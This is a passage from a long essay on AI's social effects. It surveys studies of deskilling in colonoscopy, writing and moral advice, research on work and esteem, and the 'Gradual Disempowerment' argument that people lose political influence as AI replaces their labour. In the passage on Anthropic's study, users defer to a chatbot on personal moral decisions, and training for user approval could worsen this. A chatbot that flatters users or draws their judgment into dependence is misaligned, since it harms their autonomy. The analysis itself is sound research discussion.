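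Mühlhoff's standard is too strict for routine payments, because a person can be accountable for them without judging each claim. It fits better where someone puts her name to a judgment about a particular person, as the teacher and the official do.

### Detection rates with the machine switched off

Vallor offered a hypothesis without measurements. The best-known measurements so far are of a perceptual skill, spotting adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during a colonoscopy. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after, when they were using it for other patients.

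HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study was observational, so other changes over those months could explain part of the fall. According to The Decoder, the study covered one AI system and only highly experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal for further research and says such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

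A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It measured how often 13 endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
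| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors got better results while they had AI. Without it, their results were about the same as at the start, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted this comparison for differences between patients.

This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their results are also statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The count also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had started to miss them.

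Some studies even suggest that people can learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, though it included only six endoscopists. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". One possible reason is that the AI marks a polyp the trainee was about to miss, while she can still see it on the screen. A recruit learning to assess insurance claims does not get a comparable lesson from a recommendation to refuse one, unless it also points to the evidence she overlooked.

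### Essays and personal advice

Writing an essay is closer to judging a claim. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues had 54 people from Boston-area universities write essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

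Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the unaided writers had shown in their later sessions. But each group had only nine people, and the unaided writers had already practised unaided three times, so the difference could be due to practice rather than harm from ChatGPT.

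The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) connects the experiment with "a slow hollowing-out" of human faculties, a claim that goes well beyond these data. We would expect less brain activity during an easier task. The failure to quote is more relevant to the benefit office, because an official who cannot remember what her refusal letter says cannot defend it to the claimant.

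How much judgment people hand over is harder to measure outside the laboratory. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) warns researchers not to assume that people do so, since they also ignore automated advice or abandon it after seeing a mistake. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for evidence of it in about 1.5 million real conversations. Its study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used a language model to label conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not reflect their values.

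Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand for each type and about one in 2,100 for value judgments. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include about 48,000 severe cases. Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users repeatedly asked the chatbot whether they were wrong or selfish, accepted its answer, and cut off contact with relatives because of it. One wrote, "I can't think for myself anymore", and another told the chatbot, "you're better at the moral math".

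Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that trained its chatbot to please them could make the problem worse. The study measured that potential from transcripts and did not test anyone's judgment before and after the conversations. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour is abusive may have doubted herself for years, and the chatbot's answer may be right. The study is therefore good evidence that some people defer on moral questions, but it provides little evidence about whether deferring weakened their own moral judgment.

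### Losing a skill and not using it

A person who performs badly without a machine may have lost the skill, or may still have it and not be using it. The Polish doctors had years of experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark the spot and so searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that using the machine had a negative effect on the doctors' "behaviour".

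Experiments on honesty provide a clearer example of disuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they only had to set a goal for an AI system that would do the reporting, more than 84% were dishonest, according to Neuroscience News. Participants would not have forgotten how to be honest in a few minutes, but delegation made it easier for them to cheat without stating a lie.

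The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If officials still have the skill, the office can get them to use it by giving them more time, asking for their reasons and dropping the rule that only those who disagree must write a memo. If they have lost it, those changes will make their letters longer without improving their decisions until they have retrained. A recruit who never had the skill needs to be taught from the beginning.

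To tell which problem it has, the office could switch the system off for a fortnight and give officials enough time for each file. If their decisions are poor on the first day but nearly normal by the tenth, they had probably stopped using a skill they still had. If their decisions are still poor at the end, they need training. A single test will miss a slow decline, so the office should repeat it and compare the results over the years.

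### The comparison with mental arithmetic

The strongest objection is that people have lost skills to machines before and been better off. Few adults now do long division in their heads, and it is hard to find anyone this has harmed. Voinea, Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss the comparison and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that people adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in mathematics classes. Cosmos Institute's *Authors vs. Characters* concedes that writing, numerals and maps each weakened some human ability, and that the loss has historically been worth it. On this view, the office should let its officials forget how to assess claims, just as it no longer expects them to add up payments by hand.

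Part of the reply is that somebody has to decide what to calculate before using a calculator. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that can do any specified task perfectly but has no authority to decide which purposes it should serve. People must still be able to set its aims, ask for reasons, challenge results, withdraw from the arrangement and help revise it. The benefit office might make as few errors as possible in applying a 50-metre rule that no longer identifies the people who need help to leave the house. Somebody has to notice that the rule has stopped serving its purpose, and a person who has never considered a claimant's circumstances is poorly placed to do so.

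Yao's conclusion depends partly on how he defines the machine. A real system might propose a better rule than any minister could, but the public would still have to decide whether to adopt it. If people could not judge the rule for themselves, they could only trust the machine.

People also need judgment to notice mistakes. Yao gives the example of a doctor who does not calculate every risk score but must recognise an implausible one. Similarly, a shopper who cannot multiply 17 by 23 can still see that £3,910 is far too much for 17 items at £23 each. Losing mental arithmetic was harmless partly because people kept a rough sense of what the answer should be. A shopper can also check one calculator against another, whereas two AI systems that learned from similar records may misjudge the same claimants.

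Machines may become better than people at catching one another's mistakes, which would weaken this part of the reply. People will still need to set aims and be able to explain decisions to those affected. The Cosmos Institute adds that people use judgment to decide what to delegate, much as a driver uses cruise control on the motorway but not in city traffic. Someone who loses that judgment may not realise which other abilities they should have kept.

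None of this justifies preserving every old task. Yao distinguishes obsolete tasks from the practice through which people developed an ability. Copying dates from a medical file teaches an official very little, but reading the whole file may be how she learns which details matter. The writer Andy Masley thinks it is bad to outsource thinking that builds tacit knowledge a person will need later, or that expresses care for someone else. *Outsourcing thinking* (2026) largely accepts his list but argues that it covers many more activities than he thinks. General arguments are unlikely to resolve that disagreement, so an office has to find out what each of its tasks teaches.

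### Ways to keep judgment in practice

The simplest remedy is for an official to form her own view before she sees the system's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes what it calls calibrated reliance, in which a doctor forms her own hypotheses, treats the system's output as one more piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. The review presents this as a conceptual ideal, and nobody has shown that it produces better results for patients. Forming a view first gives an official practice on every file and prompt feedback when her answer differs from the system's. But she has to do nearly all the work the system was supposed to save her, and she may get careless if she knows an answer is coming.

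Less is lost with unaided practice because it takes up only part of her work. She also knows when she decides that no recommendation will follow. The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance.

Neither remedy helps much when a recruit has no skill to maintain. Open Forum's *AI’s threat to “judgment capital”* argues that professions train their successors through laborious tasks that seem to be poor value, such as having a young lawyer work through conflicting precedents. AI can do those tasks in seconds, so employers are tempted to remove them, and nobody notices the loss until the senior people retire. The essay offers no data, but employers do have this incentive, because an office pays for a recruit's training now, while the gain comes years later and may go to another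 employer. The benefit office could have each recruit spend a year deciding whole files beside an experienced official, who would go through her mistakes with her before any letter goes out.

The experimental evidence from schools is better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Students given a version that offered hints designed with teachers and withheld the answer did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had no chatbot. The hints largely prevented the harm, apparently because students still had to work out the answers.

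Grading has to reward that effort too. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, tested two widely used grading tools and found that they tended to give higher scores to students who copied the tool's suggested wording than to students who made equally good revisions on their own. A school that relied on such tools would teach students to defer to them. Yao suggests that schools assess whether students can account for work they did with AI, for instance by explaining an essay's central claim, instead of treating the finished essay as proof of understanding.

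### The precedent of manual flying

Airlines faced this problem decades before benefit offices did. In 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew took control of an aircraft that could still fly, but they stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

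In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to train in simulators on specific manoeuvres flown by hand, including slow flight, departures and arrivals, and flight without reliable airspeed.

An experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) suggests that pilots most need to practise the thinking that manual flight requires. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Officials who have used the system for years may likewise still know how to fill in a decision form, but struggle to work out what a file leaves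 out. Their practice should therefore start from the original documents, without a summary.

Officials don't need to be as fast as pilots, because they can spend a day relearning a rule, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to take over. But they need more regular testing, because an office could misjudge claimants for years before anyone noticed, while a pilot finds out quickly when something has gone wrong.

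### Fifty claims a year

Suppose the benefit office has ten officials and each year randomly picks 500 of its 10,000 claims for them to decide unaided. Each official gets 50, or about one a week, and at two hours a claim spends 100 hours a year on this practice. The officials get 12% of the 500 wrong, or 60 claims. The system would get 8% wrong, or 40, so the practice causes 20 extra errors a year.

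Those 20 errors equal 5% of the 400 claims a year on which the system is wrong and the officials would be right. If practice helped officials correct an extra 5% of those 400 claims, without wrongly overturning others, it would prevent as many errors as it causes. Practice also limits the harm if the system breaks down. Suppose the officials' error rate would rise to 20% without practice. If the system then failed for a month, they would have to decide about 833 claims and would get about 167 wrong, compared with 100 if they had kept their skill. With one such month every three years, the errors prevented would roughly offset those caused by practice.

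Claimants in the practice group have not agreed to face a 12% chance of a wrong decision so that officials can serve later claimants better. Teaching hospitals expose patients to a similar risk, but they have a senior surgeon in the room. The office could provide a comparable safeguard by running the system on the same 500 claims and hiding its answers until the official has decided. On the figures used so far, the official and the system would disagree on 60 claims. If a second official settled 45 of those correctly before any letter went out, the office would make 35 errors on the 500 claims, five fewer than the system alone. The first official would still get her practice and would learn where she had gone wrong.

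The office can also use practice to measure how well its officials still judge, provided that the expert panel settles the same claims. With 500 claims, it can estimate their error rate to within about three percentage points. The office could replace half the claims with old files that the panel has already settled. This would save the panel some work and cut the extra errors to ten before any second review, but it would widen the margin of error to about four points, and officials could not phone the claimants in those files.

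The results are much less informative about any one official. Someone with a true error rate of 12% would make six mistakes in 50 claims on average, but could easily make two or ten by chance. Ranking officials on one year's results would mostly reward luck and give them a reason to look up the system's answer before deciding.

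## Giving people esteem when work and expertise no longer supply it

A benefits official could keep her ability to judge claims by working through fifty practice claims a year, but that would take only about 100 hours. If the office no longer needs her for the rest of the year, she still has her rights and legal capacity, and a pension or basic income could replace her salary. But she may lose esteem, because her colleagues respected her for getting hard cases right. Whether she can earn it another way depends on what the job gave her besides money.

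### What work gives besides pay

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four goods that work can provide besides money. Excellence is developing a skill or achieving something with it. Social contribution is doing something useful for society. Community is doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms. Social recognition is the regard of others. A job can supply some of these without the rest. A lonely gravedigger makes a contribution, but she may have no colleagues or admirers. Workers who make cheap ornaments may enjoy community even though the ornaments are trivial.

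Money cannot buy these goods, and most people look for them in their jobs because work takes up so much of their time. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that a just society must share out opportunities to obtain them, as it does income. They accept that a basic income would weaken the case for doing this through jobs, since people could then afford to look for these goods elsewhere.

*Good Work*, an essay on the importance of caring about social contribution, criticises this list for undervaluing the wish to do good for others. It argues that most people want to fulfil themselves through work only if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good. Sinnicks and Reeves, in *Recognition, Craft, and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'*, object to theories that treat recognition as fundamental, because the quality of what a person does matters in itself. Both criticisms count against handing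 out esteem directly. Medals for the office's former officials would mean little if the officials had done nothing to deserve them.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied unemployment, called income the manifest function of a job and identified five latent functions, benefits that people get without seeking them. A job divides up the day, keeps a person active, brings her into contact with people outside her family, involves her in a purpose larger than her own, and gives her a recognised position. Even a dull job does most of this, partly because people have to turn up. A choir can do it too, but joining is voluntary, and someone who has just lost her job may not feel like it.

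### Whether people need work for their dignity

Honneth, who counts esteem among the three forms of recognition, defends the importance of work in *The Working Sovereign* (2023). Citizens are supposed to govern themselves, but most spend the day at work, often following orders. Someone who is exhausted, badly paid and never asked for her opinion is poorly prepared for political debate. Honneth therefore wants jobs to provide enough money and free time, build some confidence, give practice in cooperating and engage the mind. Jacobin's *A Truly Free Society Demands Workplace Democracy* places him in the tradition of Hegel, for whom people need recognition in their personal lives, in politics and in the economy. Honneth is wary of a basic income because it would support people without giving them a part in the division of labour.

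This is a strong argument against bad jobs but a weaker one for keeping jobs that machines could do, because people might learn to cooperate and speak up in a tenants' association or a theatre group instead.

Catholic teaching also holds that everyone should have a part in common work, like the families who rebuild Jerusalem's wall in *Magnifica Humanitas*. John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that the value of work comes mainly from the person who does it, not from the product. If a machine built the wall faster, part of that value would therefore be lost. A Vatican note on AI from 2025 warned that letting technology increasingly replace human work would harm humanity. But the families in Jerusalem needed a wall, and it is less clear what they would have gained by building one that nobody needed.

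The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he describes paid work as structurally bad because most workers have little control over what they do and employers have power over them. In an essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, he argues that people can find all four goods in hobbies, volunteering and other leisure, but seldom do so now because their jobs take up the time.

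Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward, so a man who looks after his father without pay is not working in this sense. Danaher's claim is therefore more modest than it sounds. The larger difficulty is that a machine good enough to replace the official could also replace many volunteers. If she retired and helped claimants write their appeals, she might find that a chatbot wrote better ones. She could still pursue excellence and belong to a community, but she would have to look harder for a way to contribute. Danaher shares part of this worry, since he thinks AI could cut people off from some moral and intellectual pursuits as well as from jobs. He puts much of his hope in games, whose goals matter only to the players.

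Lamy (2026), in *L'IA et la fin de la « valeur travail »*, argues that the tie between dignity and productive activity is fairly recent. Many ancient Greeks associated labour for survival with slavery, and placed politics and contemplation above it. European nobles showed their rank partly by not working. Steady, disciplined, useful work became a mark of respectability among the commercial and professional classes, and industrial society extended that standard to almost everyone. Lamy thinks people could abandon it. He borrows from Arendt, who feared that automation would produce a society of labourers without labour, in which people had lost the one activity they knew how to value. He proposes valuing other things, such as study, conversation, art and public life, which he says requires secure incomes and institutions that give esteem outside employment.

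Historical examples can show that esteem need not depend on work, but not that people can easily give up that connection. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) grants that people could in principle find meaning elsewhere, but argues that this is little comfort to those who will soon lose their jobs. Their society still treats unemployment as failure, and many of them have built their identities around a particular occupation. He gives the example of long-haul drivers replaced by self-driving trucks. A driver who sees life on the road as part of who he is may have neither the desire nor the training to take up music, even if musicians find it deeply meaningful.

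Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack" and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation, a "meaning wipe". An official who loses her job to a system that also replaces officials everywhere else suffers both, because she cannot find the same work elsewhere and has little time to form a new identity.

Lamy and Scripter disagree less than they seem to. Lamy is mostly describing what a later society could value, while Scripter is concerned with the transition and allows that people who have never known work may have nothing to grieve. A child born this year might grow up as Lamy hopes, but Scripter's concern applies to the official, who is 52 and has spent twenty-five years learning to decide claims.

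### What happens to people without jobs

In 1933, Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their classic study of unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose only large factory had closed. About three-quarters of its families were living on unemployment relief. The researchers collected diaries and household records and timed people walking down the main street. The men had more free time than ever but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. Women walked faster and had fuller days because they still had the housework, but many wanted the factory back. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman who wanted it back, who told the Marienthal researchers, "It's not only for the money."

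But relief payments were small and eventually ran out, so the study could not separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Hussam and colleagues separated them with an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups. One group got a paid part-time job for two months, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. Another got the same money without the job, and a control group got only a small fee for answering surveys.

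The job raised an index of psychological well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. People with the job were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. The job reduced the severity of depression by nearly as much as the difference in severity between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

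The researchers then offered the workers one more week of work. About 55% of them preferred working without pay to being paid 200 taka, or $2.50, for answering a short survey. The survey payment was roughly what the average participant had in savings.

A question about families gave the best clue to the reason. Participants rated their own value to their family against that of the person who brought it the most value, whom they gave a 10. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job but lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Hussam and colleagues had presented the cash as payment for answering surveys so that it would not feel like charity, but this does not seem to have been enough for the men. The researchers could not test every explanation experimentally, and they warn against applying the results to other places or to heavier work.

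The opposite experiment took place in Marienthal from 2020 to 2024, when Austria's employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for about a year or longer. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the 62 initial participants by age, education and similar characteristics, then randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, those who already had jobs reported more structure in their days, more social contact, and a stronger sense of recognition and shared purpose than those still waiting. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory course turned it down. A comparison with unemployed people in similar towns suggested that the gains mostly lasted into later years, though only about a third of that comparison group answered the surveys.

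Participants worked between 16 and 38.5 hours a week at jobs such as carpentry, gardening and renovation. UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work* quotes a 60-year-old with several degrees who had made more than 600 job applications in three years without being hired. He now uses his skills to document the history of Marienthal for the municipality and the local museum.

The programme raised incomes as well as providing jobs, so it does not isolate the value of work as the Bangladeshi experiment does. The programme's cost is also uncertain. Oxford Martin School's *Policy Brief* (2025) forecast that it would cost slightly less per person than unemployment benefits. The later version of the evaluation, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), estimates a cost of €237 per participant a month and an income gain of €102. To justify that cost, the programme's other benefits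 would have to be worth at least the remaining €135 a month.

A larger Austrian scheme gave long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026) found that taking part raised regular employment by 43 percentage points two years after the scheme ended, but had no measurable short-run effect on health. The employment gain depends on employers still wanting to hire humans.

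People may not need many hours of work to benefit. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When people who were unemployed or outside the labour force took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental-health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further improvement. The study was observational, and people who felt better may have been more likely to find work. But the job in Bangladesh, which took about seven and a half hours a week, also made a large difference.

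Cash has a more mixed record. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50. The $1,000 group worked one to two hours less a week and spent more time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the gains were gone by the second. In a smaller German trial, about a hundred people who received €1,200 a month reported lasting gains in life satisfaction and worked as much as before. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compared 195 villages that received transfers with 100 that did not. They found that people worked no less overall, although many moved from wage labour into their own businesses. Most recipients in these trials kept working, so the trials provide little evidence about living on cash instead of a job.

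### When nearly everyone is out of work

All of these people lived in a world where adults were expected to have jobs, and some of the harm of unemployment may come from that expectation. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. They had no more to do than before, but people no longer expected them to look for work.

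Evidence from Marienthal and the refugee camps suggests that the expectation that people work is not the whole explanation. Most families in Marienthal were out of work together, and only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month. But both groups had grown up expecting to work, and both were poor. The camp job was also rare, with about five participants for every 200 adults, so it may have given them a status that they would lose if everyone had a job. No study has followed people who were secure and comfortable, had never expected to have a job, and lived among machines that could do most jobs better.

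Leisured classes are in some respects a closer precedent for esteem without work. A French nobleman could lose his rank by going into trade, and his peers thought no less of him for living off his land. Lamy would like to make the life nobles admired available to everybody. His list of what they admired includes courage, generosity, conversation and the arts, but also command, judgment and readiness to make public decisions. Nobles led armies and sat in courts, so they are poor evidence that people keep their esteem when machines make the decisions. The economist Thorstein Veblen also argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that leisure brought prestige because it proved a person was rich enough to avoid work, which it would not do if everyone had it.

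Wealthy women in Victorian England are a better comparison, since they had comfort and rank but few important decisions to make. One of them, Florence Nightingale, complained bitterly in her essay "Cassandra" that society gave women like her nothing serious to do with their minds and energy. Others were presumably happier, and she objected to being shut out of work that men were doing. Still, her essay suggests that comfort and good manners may not be enough.

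The ultra-Orthodox community in Israel offers a more hopeful example. Nearly half of its men have no paid job, and many study religious texts full-time. A gifted scholar can be poor and still have the highest standing in his neighbourhood. He studies with a partner, at fixed hours, to demanding standards that people around him understand, and the community believes his study benefits everyone. He therefore has most of what Gheaus and Herzog, and also Jahoda, say a job provides. The arrangement depends on public subsidies and often on his wife's earnings, and many other Israelis resent it, particularly the exemption from military service. People can esteem a life without paid work if they share its standards, but the taxpayers who support it may not.

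### Keeping jobs for people

A government could require employers to keep people in jobs that machines could do, or it could slow automation down. This would do most for someone like the official, whose identity depends on her occupation. But protecting her esteem is a poor reason to let her decide claims that the system would decide better, because the claimants would be worse off. It is a much better reason to protect work in which nobody suffers if a person is slower or less accurate, such as archiving a town's history.

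Sharing out the remaining work would also help. The 3,000 proposed refusals provide enough work for four full-time reviewers. The office could instead employ 16 people, each working eight hours a week for 46 weeks a year. Each would decide nearly 190 claims a year, more than three times the 50 that officials would get as practice. They would need most of their income from somewhere else, and the office would have to train and supervise four times as many people.

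This policy fails when people know their jobs are pointless. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) paid students to build Lego figures, offering a little less for each successive one. Students whose finished figures stayed on the table built 10.6 on average, while those who watched the experimenter take each figure apart built 7.2 on the same pay scale. An official whose reviews never change a decision is in a similar position.

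It is hard to tell how common such jobs already are, because surveys ask different questions. In a 2015 poll that the anthropologist David Graeber made famous, 37% of British workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. Magdalena Soffia and colleagues (2022) found that only about 5% of workers in the European Union said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. A person can feel useful to her employer without thinking that she contributes to the world. An institution that protects jobs should ask its staff, anonymously, what would go wrong if they stopped doing them. If many cannot think of anything, the institution is paying them to pretend that their work is needed.

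### Paying for care and civic service

Other work remains useful because people want a person to do it. A lonely man may want a visitor who chose to come, even if a machine is better company. A government could pay people to visit him, to look after relatives, or to maintain parks and run youth clubs. Honneth is sympathetic to a period of compulsory community service, which would give everyone a share in such work. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher discussed in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, argues that much of the anger at elites comes from a sense that prestige goes to people who manage money rather than those who produce useful things. Paying properly for care would be one response.

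The amount paid matters because people see it as a measure of what society thinks of them. A carer could reasonably take Britain's Carer's Allowance as an insult. In 2025 it was £83.30 a week for at least 35 hours of care. That is no more than £2.38 an hour, when the minimum wage for most adults was £12.21.

Payment can also spoil the esteem that comes from giving freely. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), 52% of women agreed to become blood donors without payment, compared with 30% when offered about $7. When they could give the money to charity, about 53% agreed. A secure income for carers may therefore work better than a fee for each visit.

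One sign of failure is that care stays with the people who did it before, mostly women, while everyone else finds something with more prestige. Another is that the people receiving care would rather be cared for by a machine, because a reluctant conscript could make a poor companion and some people prefer not to have a stranger wash them.

A scheme of this kind could also leave the claimant with no more esteem than she has now. She may be too ill to work on the day of her shift, and if esteem depends on service, her neighbours will have a new reason to look down on her. The organisers could find work that suits her, such as showing the benefit office which questions its forms leave out. But some people will be too ill to do anything that others would call useful.

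### Esteem without usefulness

People already esteem one another for things that nobody needs. A computer beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and chess has since become more popular. Players admire a good game between two people even though a phone could beat both of them. The same is true of running, and perhaps of amateur choirs. These examples are the best evidence for Danaher's view, because they show that being outperformed by machines does not make an achievement worthless when the point is for a person to do it.

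But few people become famous for such activities. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggests that a person's self-respect normally requires at least one association whose members appreciate what she does. She does not have to be a great singer by the world's standards if her choir values her singing. A society with many small associations, each with its own standards, would give far more people a chance of esteem than one with a single ranking.

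Governments cannot create appreciation, but they can pay for rooms, instruments and teachers, and steadily support groups that meet at fixed times. Schweiger's point that recognition has to last is a reason to avoid short projects. Jahoda's list is another, since a rehearsal gives the week some structure only if it happens every week. In a small group, such as a choir of twelve, the others also notice when someone stays at home.

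When people stop basing esteem on usefulness, they can easily base it on something worse, and may rank one another by wealth, looks or number of followers. The policy has also failed if people have money and free time but nobody relies on them for anything. To help detect this, a town could survey a sample of residents every year using the question Hussam and colleagues asked about families. Residents would rank themselves against the person who brings most value to their family, and then against the person who brings most value to a group they belong to. If the rankings fall after a basic income replaces wages, as they fell among the men who received only cash, the town should not conclude that residents are all right because their incomes are steady.

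The right mixture depends on age and circumstances. The official probably needs a job that uses what she knows, even if only for eight hours a week, and if Scripter's argument is right, she should be offered it before she loses her old one. A 20-year-old has more time to build a life around care, music or study, but schools and parents would have to stop telling her that only a career counts. The claimant has lived without the esteem of a job for years, and she would gain most if society no longer expected people to justify themselves by being useful.

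## Keeping political power with people who are no longer needed

Neighbours and choirs can give the claimant esteem, but they cannot stop a government from abolishing her benefit. Governments have had a practical reason to listen to ordinary people because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. People who lose their jobs to machines will still have the vote and their other rights at first. How long they keep those rights depends partly on whether governments have any other reason to respect them.

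### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no machine rebelled and nobody planned it. They call an economy or a government "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
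2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As machines take over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing the law.
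6. If several systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

People hold political power largely because governments depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they relied on them for money and soldiers. Governments also need people to enforce their orders, and those people can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting for them did not shoot. An automated police force would hold back in that situation only if someone had designed it to.

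Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the owners of the machines to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer need them for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. People might not notice this for years, since their incomes and public services could keep improving. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land and energy because machines can put both to more profitable use.

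### The labour share

Among other measures, Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of national income, which has reached a record low in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

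The figure does not show that AI is the cause. A separate official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from a peak of 66.2% in 1960 to 53.7% by early 2026. Most of that fall came before today's AI existed, because the measure had mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The economist Gregory Daco attributes recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far (Reuters 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

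Workers' share of income can also fall without workers getting poorer, because profits can grow faster than pay. Workers who receive half of a country's income can still strike, so the theory of gradual disempowerment has not yet had a real test.

### Resistance and delay

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, people lose power without much resistance, although conflict has shaped how societies took up earlier technologies. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. There is already some evidence of resistance. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026.

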